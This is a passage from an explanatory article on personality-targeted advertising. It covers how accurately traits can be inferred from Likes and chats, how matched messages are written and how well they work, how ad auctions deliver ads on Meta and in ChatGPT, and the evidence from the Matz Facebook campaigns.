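Sending everyone the same message yields 2 points, so imperfect estimates capture a little under a quarter of the possible targeting gain. The same calculation for the other kinds of data gives:

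| Data and method | Correlation | In the correct half | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant chat, GPT-4 (Peters and colleagues) | 0.12 | 54% | 2.1 |
| Getting-acquainted chat, GPT-4 (Peters and colleagues) | 0.22 | 57% | 2.1 |
| Facebook posts, zero-shot | 0.29 | 59% | 2.2 |
| Social-media footprints, meta-analysis | 0.35 | 61% | 2.2 |
| Job interviews, trained model | 0.37 | 62% | 2.2 |
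| Chat designed to assess personality, GPT-4 (Peters and colleagues) | 0.44 | 65% | 2.3 |
| Facebook Likes (Youyou and colleagues) | 0.56 | 69% | 2.4 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.00 | 100% | 3.0 |

These studies used different questionnaires and different people, so small differences between rows mean little. Even the best estimates of personality are far from perfect.

The example of the invented country is also rather pessimistic, because it treats everyone as fully extraverted or fully introverted. Most people are near the middle, and mistakes about them do less harm because both messages suit them about equally well. If the advantage of the right message grows in proportion to how extraverted or introverted someone is, and perfect knowledge still yields 3 points, estimates with a correlation of 0.35 yield 2.35 points and capture 35% of the possible gain. Whether this holds for real messages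 depends on how people respond to them, which no method of inferring personality can determine.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Every accuracy figure here measures agreement with a questionnaire, and questionnaires have errors too. In the 2013 study, the openness scores of people who took the test twice correlated only 0.50. Kosinski and colleagues therefore describe Likes as roughly as informative about openness as the test itself. This is true partly because the test was short and noisy. If the noise is random, even a perfect measure of openness could correlate at most √0.50, or about 0.71, with the test scores. Dividing 0.43, the correlation between the Likes-based predictions and the test scores, by 0.71 suggests that the predictions correlated about 0.6 with the volunteers' underlying openness.

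This correction doesn't help with errors that are the same every time. If people consistently describe themselves as more conscientious than they are, a model fitted to their answers will reproduce the exaggeration. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, object more broadly that questionnaires risk oversimplifying personality. They used language models to score people's own open-ended accounts instead, but researchers still need something to check those scores against.

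Old data can still be useful for inferring personality. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024) compared 601 Italian Facebook users' answers to a recent short questionnaire with Likes they had clicked up to ten years earlier. Extraverts had liked more nightclub and restaurant pages, and conscientious people had clicked fewer Likes of nearly every kind. The correlations were small, with the strongest around 0.15, but most were about as strong for old Likes as for recent ones. Openness was the exception and was more closely related to recent Likes.

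The study grouped pages into broad topics, and the link between Likes and personality may be less stable for individual pages. If a little-known band with introverted fans has a hit, its new fans will be more like everybody else, and a Like for the band will no longer be a useful clue to introversion. A model fitted before the hit will keep classifying new fans as introverts until someone refits it. Writing may also become less informative as more people write with the help of chatbots. Mainz University reports that AI-generated texts have characteristic personality traits, so a post that a chatbot has polished may partly reflect the chatbot's traits.

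Models may also be less accurate for people unlike those they were trained on. The 2013 volunteers were Americans with an average age of about 26, and 62% were women. Peters and colleagues found only minor differences in accuracy between demographic groups, but all their participants were American, and they call the finding preliminary.

Zaman and Garimella's main study is more worrying. They took the ChatGPT logs of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people described themselves, and asked Llama 3.3, an open language model, to infer each user's age group, gender and country. It labelled half of the women as men, placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age group, and gave the wrong country for about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis, often calling them American or British. Its explanations relied on stereotypes, such as that technical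 questions come from men and fluent English from Americans. These errors concern demographics, but a model with such assumptions could easily misjudge personality too, for instance by mistaking the ordinary politeness of one country for unusual agreeableness.

Some errors would be easy to correct if the sender knew about them. In the study by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to underestimate people's traits. A sender who called everyone below the midpoint of the scale an introvert would therefore misclassify many extraverts. Ranking people against each other would avoid the problem.

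A model whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy is harder to correct for. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. According to 360info, Marco Piastra and Patrizia Catellani asked ChatGPT-4 to infer people's Big Five traits from their writing, and found that it often reported high confidence when the text was too short or uninformative to support a judgement.

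With a well-calibrated model, a sender could tailor messages for people whose estimates are likely to be right and send others a good generic message. At a correlation of 0.35, and again assuming bell curves, the model puts someone in the correct half about 77% of the time if their estimate is two standard deviations from the average estimate, but only about 51% of the time if it is a tenth of a standard deviation away.

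## How is a message written to fit a personality trait?

In published experiments, the writer typically starts with a motive that people high in the trait tend to share, picks the product benefit that serves it, and chooses a tone and pictures to match. The product and the facts about it stay the same across versions.

Suppose a railway company wants to sell the same weekend ticket to extraverts and introverts. The ad for extraverts could show friends laughing on a platform and promise a night out in a new city. The ad for introverts could show a window seat and a book, and promise two hours of quiet. Both ads could be true, since each leaves out what the other stresses. A company once had to pay a copywriter for every version, but language models can now write them.

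### One phone, five advertisements

Jacob Hirsh, Sonia Kang and Galen Bodenhausen ran the best-known test of this method in 2012. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they recruited 324 people and wrote five ads for a mobile phone, one for each Big Five trait. Each ad put a picture of the phone next to a paragraph of text, and only the text's appeal changed. Hirsh described two of the ads to the public radio station WAMC, and the association's summary covers the rest:

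| Trait | What the ad appealed to |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | Keeping in touch with friends and being where the excitement is |
| Conscientiousness | Being productive and achieving goals |
| Neuroticism | Staying safe and secure |
| Agreeableness | Belonging, compassion and getting on with others |
| Openness | Intellectual and artistic interests |

Participants filled in a personality questionnaire and judged all five ads by responding to statements such as "I find this advertisement to be persuasive" and "I would purchase this product after seeing this advertisement". For all five traits, people who scored higher on the trait gave higher ratings to the ad written for it.

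The experiment shows that one product can be advertised with five different appeals, but it probably overstates how well the method works. Participants saw the five versions together and could compare them, while someone scrolling through a website sees only one. Some of the statements were about the ad and not the phone, and nobody had to buy anything. The researchers also had each person's own questionnaire answers, which are more accurate than anything an advertiser could infer from Likes or posts.

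### Scoring a text for trait appeal

A writer can misjudge which readers a text will suit, and can check by asking some readers or having a computer score the text. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, built a scoring model from the stories people chose to read on Reddit, a discussion site. They used four communities where members post fiction and comment on it, because a comment is good evidence that the commenter has read the story.

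The team first gave 1,105 members a Big Five questionnaire and trained BERT, a language model, to estimate their scores from their comments. For members left out of the training, the estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.33 on average. The team then used the model to estimate the personalities of 10,050 other members and, for each one, picked a story that the member had commented on favourably.

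BERT can also turn a story into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its wording and meaning. The team combined these numbers into a score for each trait, using a regression similar to the one Kosinski and colleagues had used on Likes. A high openness score means the text resembles the stories that open people choose to read. Anyone can score a new text, such as an advertisement, without knowing anything about its readers.

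The scores are only weakly related to individual readers' traits. Their average correlation with the readers' estimated traits was 0.13, and it fell to 0.05 when the team checked the scores against the questionnaire answers of 939 of the original volunteers. In that check, only neuroticism (0.11) and openness (0.10) did better than chance, and the correlation for extraversion was zero. If scores and traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.10 places 53% of people in the correct half for a trait.

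The model did better at sorting advertisements. Simchon and colleagues used it to score more than 1,500 political ads aimed at British Facebook users, and took 20 from the top tenth for openness and 20 from the bottom tenth. Fifty people in Britain then rated how much openness each ad conveyed, and gave the high-scoring ads significantly higher ratings. So the model can separate ads very high in openness from ads very low in it, at least roughly. The team did not test whether open people found the high-scoring ads more persuasive. The model would also be poor at identifying extravert ads, because it could not predict readers' extraversion.

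Simchon and colleagues found that the scores depended more on style, such as pronouns and other function words, than on subject matter. For example, people with high estimated neuroticism tended to choose stories with a lot of self-focused language, which was also common in their own comments. So a writer who changes the benefit a message promotes but not its style may miss part of what appeals to a group.

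### Why might a matched message persuade?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for how matching a message to personality affects persuasion, and these lead to different predictions. One is personal relevance, the idea that people read a message more closely if it concerns something they care about. An extravert, for example, may skim an ad about battery life but stop at one about parties. Close reading helps a message with good arguments and harms one with bad arguments, so researchers can test this explanation by writing a strong and a weak version of each message and seeing whether matching widens the gap in persuasiveness between them. Wheeler concluded in a 2001 dissertation, cited by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, that matching a message to people's view of their own personality can make them think harder about it.

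Another explanation is that a matched message is easier to take in and feels right, and that readers mistake this feeling for a good opinion of the product. If so, matching should help weak arguments about as much as strong ones, because readers are not weighing the arguments.

A matched message may also persuade people because it fits their self-image. If so, matching should have larger effects for products that some people buy to show what sort of person they are, such as T-shirts, than for products like hammers, which few people buy for that reason. Experiments on self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to the people around one, give this explanation some support. High self-monitors respond more to appeals about social norms, and low self-monitors to appeals about quality. But the results would be the same if people just preferred to hear about the benefits they want and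 self-image played no part.

Some studies have measured what happens between reading a message and being persuaded by it. Sherman, Mann and Updegraff (2006) matched health messages to whether people are motivated more by seeking good outcomes or by avoiding bad ones. Participants' confidence that they could do what the message recommended helped to explain their intention to do it. This suggests that a matched message may also persuade by making an action seem more achievable. However, the researchers did not vary confidence directly, so something else could have raised both confidence and intentions.

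Simchon and colleagues cite a 2021 study of social-media ads by Winter, Maslowska and Vos, in which messages matched to personality seemed to attract more attention and engagement but did not consistently change attitudes. The relevance explanation is consistent with this result if the ads' arguments were mediocre, in which case a sender would gain more from better arguments than from better matching.

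More than one of these explanations could be true, for different people or products. No experiment described here tests all of them against each other, so it is still unclear which apply.

### What 702 experiments found

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found an average advantage of r = .20 for matched messages, based on 5,251 comparisons involving 206,482 people. With so much data, the average is quite precise (95% confidence interval .18 to .22). But the effects vary widely from one comparison to another. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new comparison should fall 95% of the time, runs from −.38 to .66.

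A negative effect means the matched message did worse. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that about half of all effects are .20 or higher and about a tenth are −.20 or lower. If the effects follow a bell curve with the spread they report, about a quarter are below zero. They therefore advise testing matched messages on a small scale first.

The average also depends on what the researchers measured:

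| Outcome | Average advantage of the matched message (r) |
|---|---|
| Attitudes | .21 |
| Intentions | .19 |
| Behaviour that researchers observed | .18 |
| Behaviour that people reported themselves | .08 |

These figures are for direct comparisons between a matched message and another message. The low figure for self-reported behaviour may be partly due to the many trials on smoking, which is hard to change by any method. The high figures for attitudes and intentions describe short-term effects, because researchers nearly always measured them on the same day. Only nine comparisons, from two studies, measured attitudes between one and six months later, and none did so after six months.

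Only some of the experiments behind the .20 figure dealt with personality, so it is not an estimate for personality traits. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues broke down their results by thirteen factors, none of which separates the Big Five from other characteristics. The closest figure is r = .17, for messages fitted to something about the person rather than the situation, and it also covers messages fitted to values and culture.

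The average leaves out two of the best-known personality studies. The meta-analysis excluded the Facebook experiments by Matz and colleagues because their samples were so large that they would have dominated the average. Including them and one other huge study would have raised the average number of participants per study from 293 to 40,655. The reviewers also thought the uneven group sizes suggested that Matz and colleagues had not assigned people to ads at random. A different rule would have excluded the phone experiment because it showed every message to every participant.

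Messages fitted to the situation did slightly better than messages fitted to the person (r = .22 against .17). This is weak evidence for macro-targeting, because the experiments had little to do with regions or the weather. Most of them either matched the message to the purpose of a product, such as advertising chocolate by its taste and granola bars by their nutrition, or used a short task to bring a motive to mind just before people read the message. Advertisers can easily match a message to a product's purpose, but this requires no targeting, because everyone can see the same ad.

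Messages fitted to several characteristics did better than messages fitted to fewer, by an average of r = .16. David Rand's team found no such benefit for political messages, so a sender can't assume that adding traits will help. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues also found larger effects for short messages that people saw once than for long or repeated ones. This would fit the idea that matched messages feel right without much thought. But the long, repeated messages came disproportionately from smoking trials, which also measured their results later, so the comparison is not a fair test.

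### When matching fails or backfires

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues acknowledge that mismatched messages sometimes persuade better than matched ones, and cite a review by Teeny and colleagues (2021) among their examples. This could happen if matching makes people read more closely, as in the relevance explanation. A matched ad with poor arguments could then do worse than a mismatched ad that people barely notice.

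Mismatched messages can also put people off. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, distinguish messages that conflict with a person's motives from messages that are merely unrelated to them. For example, an ad that promotes volunteering as good for one's career does nothing for someone with no career ambitions, but one that tells people to put aside their selfish desires may annoy someone who volunteers partly for their own benefit. That person may argue against the message, think less of the sender or stop reading.

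In one experiment, 689 American adults rated how important six motives for volunteering were to them, such as learning something or advancing a career. Each then read one of seven messages about a fictional volunteer organisation and answered questions about joining it. Messages that conflicted with a motive were less persuasive than messages that didn't address people's motives, and the gap was larger when the motive was one of the person's strongest.

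The second experiment tested political messages on 1,101 Americans, split almost evenly between liberals, moderates and conservatives. This time the researchers could compare both matched and mismatched messages with neutral ones. Appeals to the other side's values reduced persuasion by more than appeals to people's own values increased it. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not choose the analysis to suit the result.

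This matters a great deal to a sender who has to guess people's traits. Suppose a neutral message moves people 2 points, a matched one 2.5 and a mismatched one only 0.5. Matching gains half a point when the guess is right and loses a point and a half when it is wrong. The share of correct guesses at which tailoring breaks even is:

harm of a mismatch ÷ (benefit of a match + harm of a mismatch) = 1.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5) = 75%

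With estimates that correlate 0.35 with the true trait, only 61% of guesses are right, and the average shift is about 1.7 points. Sending everyone the neutral message would work better. Even the estimates from Facebook Likes, which put 69% of people in the correct half, would not be accurate enough for targeting to beat it. In the invented country of messages A and B, by contrast, a match helped as much as a mismatch hurt, so targeting worked with any guesses better than chance.

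A message that doesn't fit a reader's personality may put them off less than one that doesn't fit their politics. An introvert who reads that a phone will take her to the excitement may be indifferent to the ad. She would be more likely to dislike one that implied quiet people were missing out on life. Writers can reduce this risk by stressing what one group likes without criticizing the other.

Another option is to put both appeals into one message, but this can weaken each of them. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that matched messages beat mixed appeals and generic messages by the same margin, r = .17. Matching also offers little when nearly everyone in the audience is alike. If 90% of a group share a motive, one message written for that motive will work almost as well and cost less.

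Even a correct estimate of someone's personality can lead to the wrong message on a particular day, because a trait describes how a person usually is, and people often act out of character. An extravert who has just come home from three days of meetings may prefer an ad aimed at introverts, such as one showing a book and a window seat.

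## How does the message reach the people it was written for?

Ad platforms let advertisers choose people by age, location and interests, but not by personality. A sender with one ad for extraverts and another for introverts can use a proxy for personality, upload a list of people it has already profiled, or contact people directly. It can also let the platform's software choose who sees each ad by predicting who will respond.

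### From a Like to an audience

The beauty retailer's campaign used Likes as a proxy for personality, choosing them by the average extraversion of their fans. Matz and colleagues started with 65,536 Likes from American myPersonality users. They dropped Likes with fewer than 400 fans, because a small group's average can be extreme by chance. They also dropped any Like whose fans averaged more than 0.2 standard deviations from the mean on one of the other four traits. Extraverts tend to score lower on neuroticism, so without this step an "extravert" Like might have picked out calm people instead.

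From the rest, they took the most extreme Likes that Facebook offered advertisers as "Interests". They used eight at each end according to the methods section, or ten according to the main text. They entered these into Facebook's ad tool, which showed the ads to British women aged 18 to 40 associated with at least one of them. Because the tool could combine Likes only with "or", the team could not target women who liked both "Making People Laugh" and "Meeting New People", which would have been stronger evidence of extraversion.

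The resulting audiences were quite mixed. Fans of the extravert Likes averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean, and fans of the introvert Likes only 0.20 below it. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with the usual spread, about 71% of the extravert group were more extraverted than average, but only 58% of the introvert group were less extraverted than average. Facebook's interest categories are also looser than Likes. Waller, in *Investigations and Tools*, quotes a Facebook spokesperson as saying that the company also assigns interests based on the ads people click. Some women in the introvert audience may therefore never have clicked a Like on the list.

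Targeting people through a proxy for personality, such as a page they follow, can also reveal their personality to the advertiser. Matz and colleagues point out that a company could advertise a questionnaire only to followers of a page that strongly predicts introversion. Anyone who clicked the link and gave their name would unknowingly reveal to the company that they were probably introverted.

### Lists, lookalikes and direct contact

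A company with its own customer data does not need a proxy. A bookshop that has estimated its customers' extraversion from their purchases could upload two lists of email addresses, and the platform would match the addresses to accounts and show the people on each list a different ad. Advertisers call such a list a custom audience. OpenAI, which began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, offers them too. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, an advertiser can restrict a campaign to a list only if the list matches at least 25,000 users, and cannot see who they are. An advertiser can also raise its bid up to tenfold for people on a list.

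Platforms can also build lists from users' behaviour. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, showed short factual videos to Instagram users who did not follow the news. Meta, which owns Instagram, let the researchers make an anonymous list of the 690,470 accounts that had played at least half of a video, so that those accounts would not see it again.

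To build a lookalike audience, an advertiser gives the platform a list of people, and the platform finds other users who resemble them. Dobber and colleagues report that almost all Dutch political parties have used Facebook's version, for example to find people similar to members who share some characteristic. If the list contained people who had scored high on an extraversion questionnaire, the platform would find users who resembled them in whatever ways its data could capture. Those might be other extraverts, but if students had filled in most of the questionnaires, they might also be other students, and the advertiser could not easily tell which.

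A lookalike can reproduce a characteristic that the platform has tried to leave out. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) examined Special Ad Audiences, a type of lookalike that Facebook designed for job, housing and credit ads and that did not use age or gender. Ads sent to one built from a list of Facebook employees still went mainly to men aged 25 to 34. Credit ads sent to an audience built from random Americans also reached more men than women, so the employee list explains only part of the skew.

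With email and text messages, the sender decides who gets which version and can easily assign versions at random. However, the sender can reach only people whose contact details it has.

An app or chatbot can both profile people and persuade them. The chatbot that Peters and colleagues instructed to assess people's personality could, in principle, have used its estimate to word its next reply. Businesses are getting tools for such conversations. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published in November, cover "Business Agents", AI representatives that talk to users on an advertiser's behalf. OpenAI promises users that an advertiser will see only the messages they send directly to that advertiser, but those messages are a digital footprint too. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* set tighter rules for political campaigns, which may not use its tools to write messages for segments of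 voters, work out which voter should get which message, or run chatbots that talk to the public.

### How the auction picks the viewer

An advertiser's budget usually pays for only part of the audience it has chosen, so the platform has to decide which members see the ad. This automatic choice, based on predicted response, is delivery optimisation. Instagram explains that each time a user is due to see an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads whose audiences include that person. It scores each one on the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality, which it judges partly from people's reactions. The ad with the highest total wins. Leaving out quality and various adjustments, the score is roughly:

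value of showing this ad to this person = bid × estimated chance that the person responds

Suppose the railway company bids £10 per ticket sold and aims both its ads, the laughing friends and the window seat, at all adults in Leeds. Anna follows nightclubs and festivals, and Meta's model gives her a 0.3% chance of buying after the first ad and 0.1% after the second. The ads are therefore worth 3p and 1p in the auction to show her an ad. If the best rival ad is worth 2p, Anna sees the laughing friends but not the window seat. For Ben, who follows a chess club and a library, the estimates are the other way round, so he sees the window seat. The company has sorted its customers by something close to extraversion without specifying that trait.

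The estimates differ even before anyone has clicked. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) describes an experiment with political ads that looked identical to users but appeared to Facebook's software to link to different websites. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with a link to Bernie Sanders's campaign page as with a link to Donald Trump's. People's reactions can't explain the gap, because everyone saw the same ad.

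Early responses then change the estimates. If the first few people to buy after seeing the laughing friends happen to be festival fans, Meta raises its estimates for other festival fans and shows the ad to more of them, so more of the next buyers are festival fans too. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes this as a problem for experiments, since early engagement can cause different versions of an ad to reach different users as the campaign goes on.

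Meta's models don't need a personality score to do this. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 numbers that Meta keeps for each user and uses to rank ads. They summarise the user's behaviour, including which pages they have liked and how often they click on ads. Kosinski and colleagues could estimate extraversion from 100 numbers that summarised volunteers' Likes, so Meta's 72 probably contain some information about personality too, though Burtch and colleagues did not test this.

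Optimisation also won't necessarily match ads to personality, because it targets the outcome the advertiser pays for. In the beauty campaign, the introverted audience clicked more than the extraverted one whichever ads it saw (0.35% and 0.36%, against 0.31% and 0.32%), so software optimising for clicks might have sent both kinds of ad to introverts. Purchases did depend on the match. Introverts bought at a rate of 0.016% after introvert ads and 0.008% after extravert ads, while extraverts bought at rates of 0.011% and 0.014% after the same ads. Software optimising for purchases could have learned to match ads to personality, but the whole campaign produced only 390 purchases to learn from.

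### Why two ads in one campaign reach different people

Researchers call this pattern divergent delivery. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) give the example of a Houston landscaper who tests two ads on the same audience of well-off homeowners. One ad shows attractive gardens and the other stresses saving water. The platform shows the water ad to more people who comment on nature posts. If that ad brings in more customers, the landscaper can't tell whether its message was better or whether nature lovers would have responded to any of her ads. The platform's reports don't resolve this because they break down the results by broad groups such as age and gender. Braun and Schwartz add that advertisers can't switch off the platform's predictions, even during a test.

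Critics have raised the same objection to the Facebook experiments on personality.

Burtch and colleagues measured how common the problem is in 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran on Meta's platforms in spring 2025. These tests compare versions of an ad or campaign. If the versions had reached similar people, about 5% of the audience comparisons would have been statistically significant by chance. Instead, 25% were, and in 22% of all comparisons the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Meta's "Lift" tests, which compare people who can see an ad with a control group who can't, had no such imbalance. Meta runs the same auction for both groups and removes the ad at the last moment for the control group.

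Four of the five authors work for Meta, and the paper presents divergent delivery as an intentional feature that lets advertisers see how each ad would perform in normal use. That is reasonable for a shop choosing between two ads, but it doesn't help a psychologist who wants to know whether the wording made the difference. The team found no imbalance in tests whose versions had identical settings, including where on Meta's platforms the ads appeared. Only 20 of the advertisers' tests did, so there is little evidence that matching the settings prevents imbalance.

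The people shown an ad can be very different from the targeted audience as a whole. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* tested different job ads on the same audience of random Americans, which was expected to be roughly balanced between men and women. Supermarket job ads reached an audience that was 72% female, while ads for jobs in AI reached one that was 66% male. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that the advertiser's budget also affects who sees an ad, and that the audiences for real job and housing ads skewed by gender and race even with neutral targeting settings.

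An advertiser can counter this by giving each group its own budget, but narrower targeting costs more. *Into the Unknown* (2026) recommends also setting aside money for people whose group the advertiser doesn't know, which reduces the extra cost. Experimenters can try to reach everybody. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, the researchers gave each version the same budget, launched them together, and aimed to show each user one ad only once. They ran the ads for weeks, until they had reached nearly the whole audience and the platform had few people left to choose between.

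### What advertisers can select in late 2026

Advertisers have lost much of the detail that proxies rely on. Meta (2021) gave them until 17 March 2022 to remove discontinued targeting options from their campaigns. Wertz and colleagues had been excluding followers of named outlets such as CNN and Fox News, and in January 2022 they had to switch to general categories such as "Newspapers". Meta still offered more than 600 segments in 2023, by Ahmadi and colleagues' count. In *Version 24.0* (2025), a notice to developers, Meta announced that it was merging more interests into groups. Older campaigns that used the affected options had to change or stop running by 15 January 2026. If Meta folded a single series such as "Stargate" into science-fiction television, the broader category would probably be a weaker sign of introversion.

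The remaining interests also restrict delivery less than they used to. Swipe Insight's *Meta Ads update makes detailed targeting mostly a suggestion*, a trade summary, reports that for common goals such as sales or link clicks, Meta can show ads to people outside the chosen interests and advertisers can't prevent it. Meta argues that wider audiences work better. It reported that the median cost per conversion fell by 22.6% when campaigns stopped excluding people by interest, according to MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options*.

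Meta has an obvious interest in that result, but Ahmadi and colleagues found something similar in 2022. An Austrian ad agency spent €1,900 on each of three Facebook campaigns for a car dealer. One went to all adults in the Vienna region, one to adults interested in cars, and one to adults interested in the dealer's brand and in particular types of car. Neither targeted campaign did better than the untargeted one. A likely reason is that Facebook was already looking for probable customers among all the adults in the region.

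Outside data is also harder to use. In 2018 Facebook closed Partner Categories, which let advertisers target audiences supplied by data brokers. OpenAI accepts only lists that advertisers have compiled from their own data, and its terms prohibit adding information from brokers.

Platforms can now also draw on people's conversations with AI. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use chats with its AI assistant to choose posts and ads in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking, for example, might see ads for hiking boots. Meta promises not to base ads on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Personality is not on the list, so a chat that suggests someone is outgoing or anxious could presumably affect the ads they see. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI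 interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, the policy covers the AI's answers as well as the user's questions, and also what other people tell the AI about a user.

OpenAI shows ads below ChatGPT's answers to adults on its Free and Go plans. Advertisers can't choose a personality there either. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they can write "context hints" that describe the conversations where their product would be relevant. OpenAI then picks ads using the current chat and, if the user allows personalised ads, past chats and ChatGPT's memory. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

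OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) ban political ads and keep all ads out of conversations involving personal health or emotional vulnerability, such as grief or loneliness. Some of the most revealing conversations should therefore contain no ads, although the policy does not address what OpenAI can learn from a chat.

OpenAI can also adapt the ad itself. Its advertiser terms allow AI tools to rewrite an ad to suit the context of a user's conversation, and depending on the campaign's settings, the advertiser may not review each version. The terms don't mention personality, and they forbid advertisers from using the tools to infer private information about users. But if the tools respond to how a person writes as well as what they ask about, some ads could be tailored to personality without any advertiser asking for it.

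## Do personality-matched product ads change what people do?

Participants in the phone experiment only said which ads they liked. Matz and colleagues tested whether matched ads change behaviour by running Facebook campaigns for three real products: a retailer's beauty products, a crossword app and a puzzle game. The campaigns reached about 3.7 million people, and in all three, the ads written for the audience's personality sold more than the comparison ads.

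Critics objected that Facebook may have shown each ad to a different kind of person, and that the gains may not cover the cost of producing the ads. By the campaigns' own figures, a single good ad for everyone would have captured much or all of the benefit in two of the three campaigns.

### The beauty campaign

For the beauty retailer, designers made extravert and introvert ads by changing the words and pictures. A panel of 38 women, 16 of them psychology postgraduates, rated the extravert ads as much more extraverted. The team then aimed both sets of ads at both audiences:

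| Audience | Ads | People reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 reached | Cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Introvert (matched) | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 | £7.80 |
| Introverted | Extravert | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 | £15.93 |
| Extraverted | Extravert (matched) | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 | £8.32 |
| Extraverted | Introvert | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 | £10.41 |

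The two matched rows add up to 238 purchases and the mismatched rows to 152. The ratio of 1.54 and the difference of roughly 5 purchases per 100,000 people reached are calculated from these totals. Allowing for chance, the true difference could plausibly be about 3 to 8 per 100,000. The retailer had to show about 19,000 women a matched ad instead of a mismatched one to gain one extra customer.

Most of this difference came from the introverted audience, where matching almost doubled the purchase rate. In the extraverted audience it raised the rate by about a quarter, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. This is a little surprising, because the Likes that the team used to find introverts were much weaker indicators of personality than the ones it used to find extraverts. If personality fit caused the effect, it should have been larger in the extraverted audience.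 The extravert ads may have put introverts off more than the introvert ads put off extraverts, but the experiment can't show this.

Matched and mismatched ads had the same click-through rate, but about 4.6% of those who clicked on a matched ad bought something, compared with 3.0% for a mismatched ad. Perhaps the matched ads attracted women who were more interested in the products, or put those who clicked in a better mood to buy. But the same pattern would appear if Facebook had shown the matched ads to more of the women who were likely to buy anyway.

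In the table, the introvert ads did better overall, averaging 13.6 purchases per 100,000 across the two audiences. Giving each audience its matched ads produced 15.1. Matching therefore added roughly 1.5 purchases per 100,000 compared with showing everyone the introvert ads, less than a third of the headline difference. This gain depends entirely on the extraverted audience's preference for extravert ads, so it too could be due to chance.

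### The crossword campaign

The crossword campaign matched ads to openness. The team selected ten Likes for high openness and ten for low openness. The high-openness list included "Philosophy", and the low-openness list included the game "Farm Town" and the musician "Uncle Kracker". According to the British Psychological Society, liking the BBC drama *The Fall* was also associated with high openness.

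The designers built one ad around words such as "traditional" and "down to earth", and another around words such as "imaginative" and "unconventional". Both ads ran for twelve days in the United States on Facebook, Instagram and Audience Network, which places Facebook's ads in other companies' apps and websites.

| Audience | Ad | People reached | Clicks | Click-through rate | Installs | Installs per 1,000 reached |
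|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness | Low-openness (matched) | 18,210 | 296 | 1.6% | 174 | 9.6 |
| Low openness | High-openness | 8,926 | 112 | 1.3% | 37 | 4.1 |
| High openness | High-openness (matched) | 29,277 | 427 | 1.5% | 140 | 4.8 |
| High openness | Low-openness | 27,763 | 295 | 1.1% | 149 | 5.4 |

Overall, people who saw a matched ad were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app. The effect on installs came entirely from the low-openness audience, which installed the app more than twice as often after the low-openness ad as after the high-openness ad. The high-openness audience also installed it slightly more often after the low-openness ad, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

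The company would therefore have done at least as well on installs by showing everyone the low-openness ad, so the targeting gain was zero even though matching had a statistically significant effect. Li and Brunskill warn about this situation.

Looking only at clicks would have led to the opposite conclusion, because each audience clicked more on the ad matched to its personality. But in both audiences, only about a third of the people who clicked on the high-openness ad installed the app, compared with 51% to 59% for the low-openness ad, assuming that every install followed a click. The high-openness ad may have made people curious without making them want a crossword.

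### The puzzle-game campaign

The third product was a game in which players shoot bubbles. Its maker already advertised to American women aged 35 and over who were connected with similar games, such as Farmville, and the team kept that audience. They looked up the similar games in the myPersonality database and found that the fans' average extraversion was a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 60% of this audience was more introverted than average, though Matz and colleagues call it highly introverted.

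The company's standard ad read "Ready? FIRE! Grab the latest puzzle shooter now! Intense action and brain-bending puzzles!" The team's version for introverts read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Both ads used the same picture.

| Ad | People reached | Clicks | Click-through rate | Installs | Install rate | Cost per install |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to introverts | 209,480 | 1,537 | 0.73% | 784 | 0.37% | $2.91 |
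| Company's standard ad | 324,770 | 1,830 | 0.56% | 1,053 | 0.32% | $3.21 |

The tailored ad produced about 50 more installs per 100,000 people reached, a ratio of 1.15 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.27), and cut the cost of each install by about 9%. This is the most useful of the three comparisons for an advertiser because only it tests a tailored ad against the ad the company would otherwise have used.

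This experiment is also the weakest evidence about personality, because no extraverted audience saw the two ads. Women over 35 who play casual games may prefer an invitation to relax over a promise of intense action whatever their personality, although the team's supplementary analysis provides some evidence against this explanation.

### Did Facebook pick the buyers?

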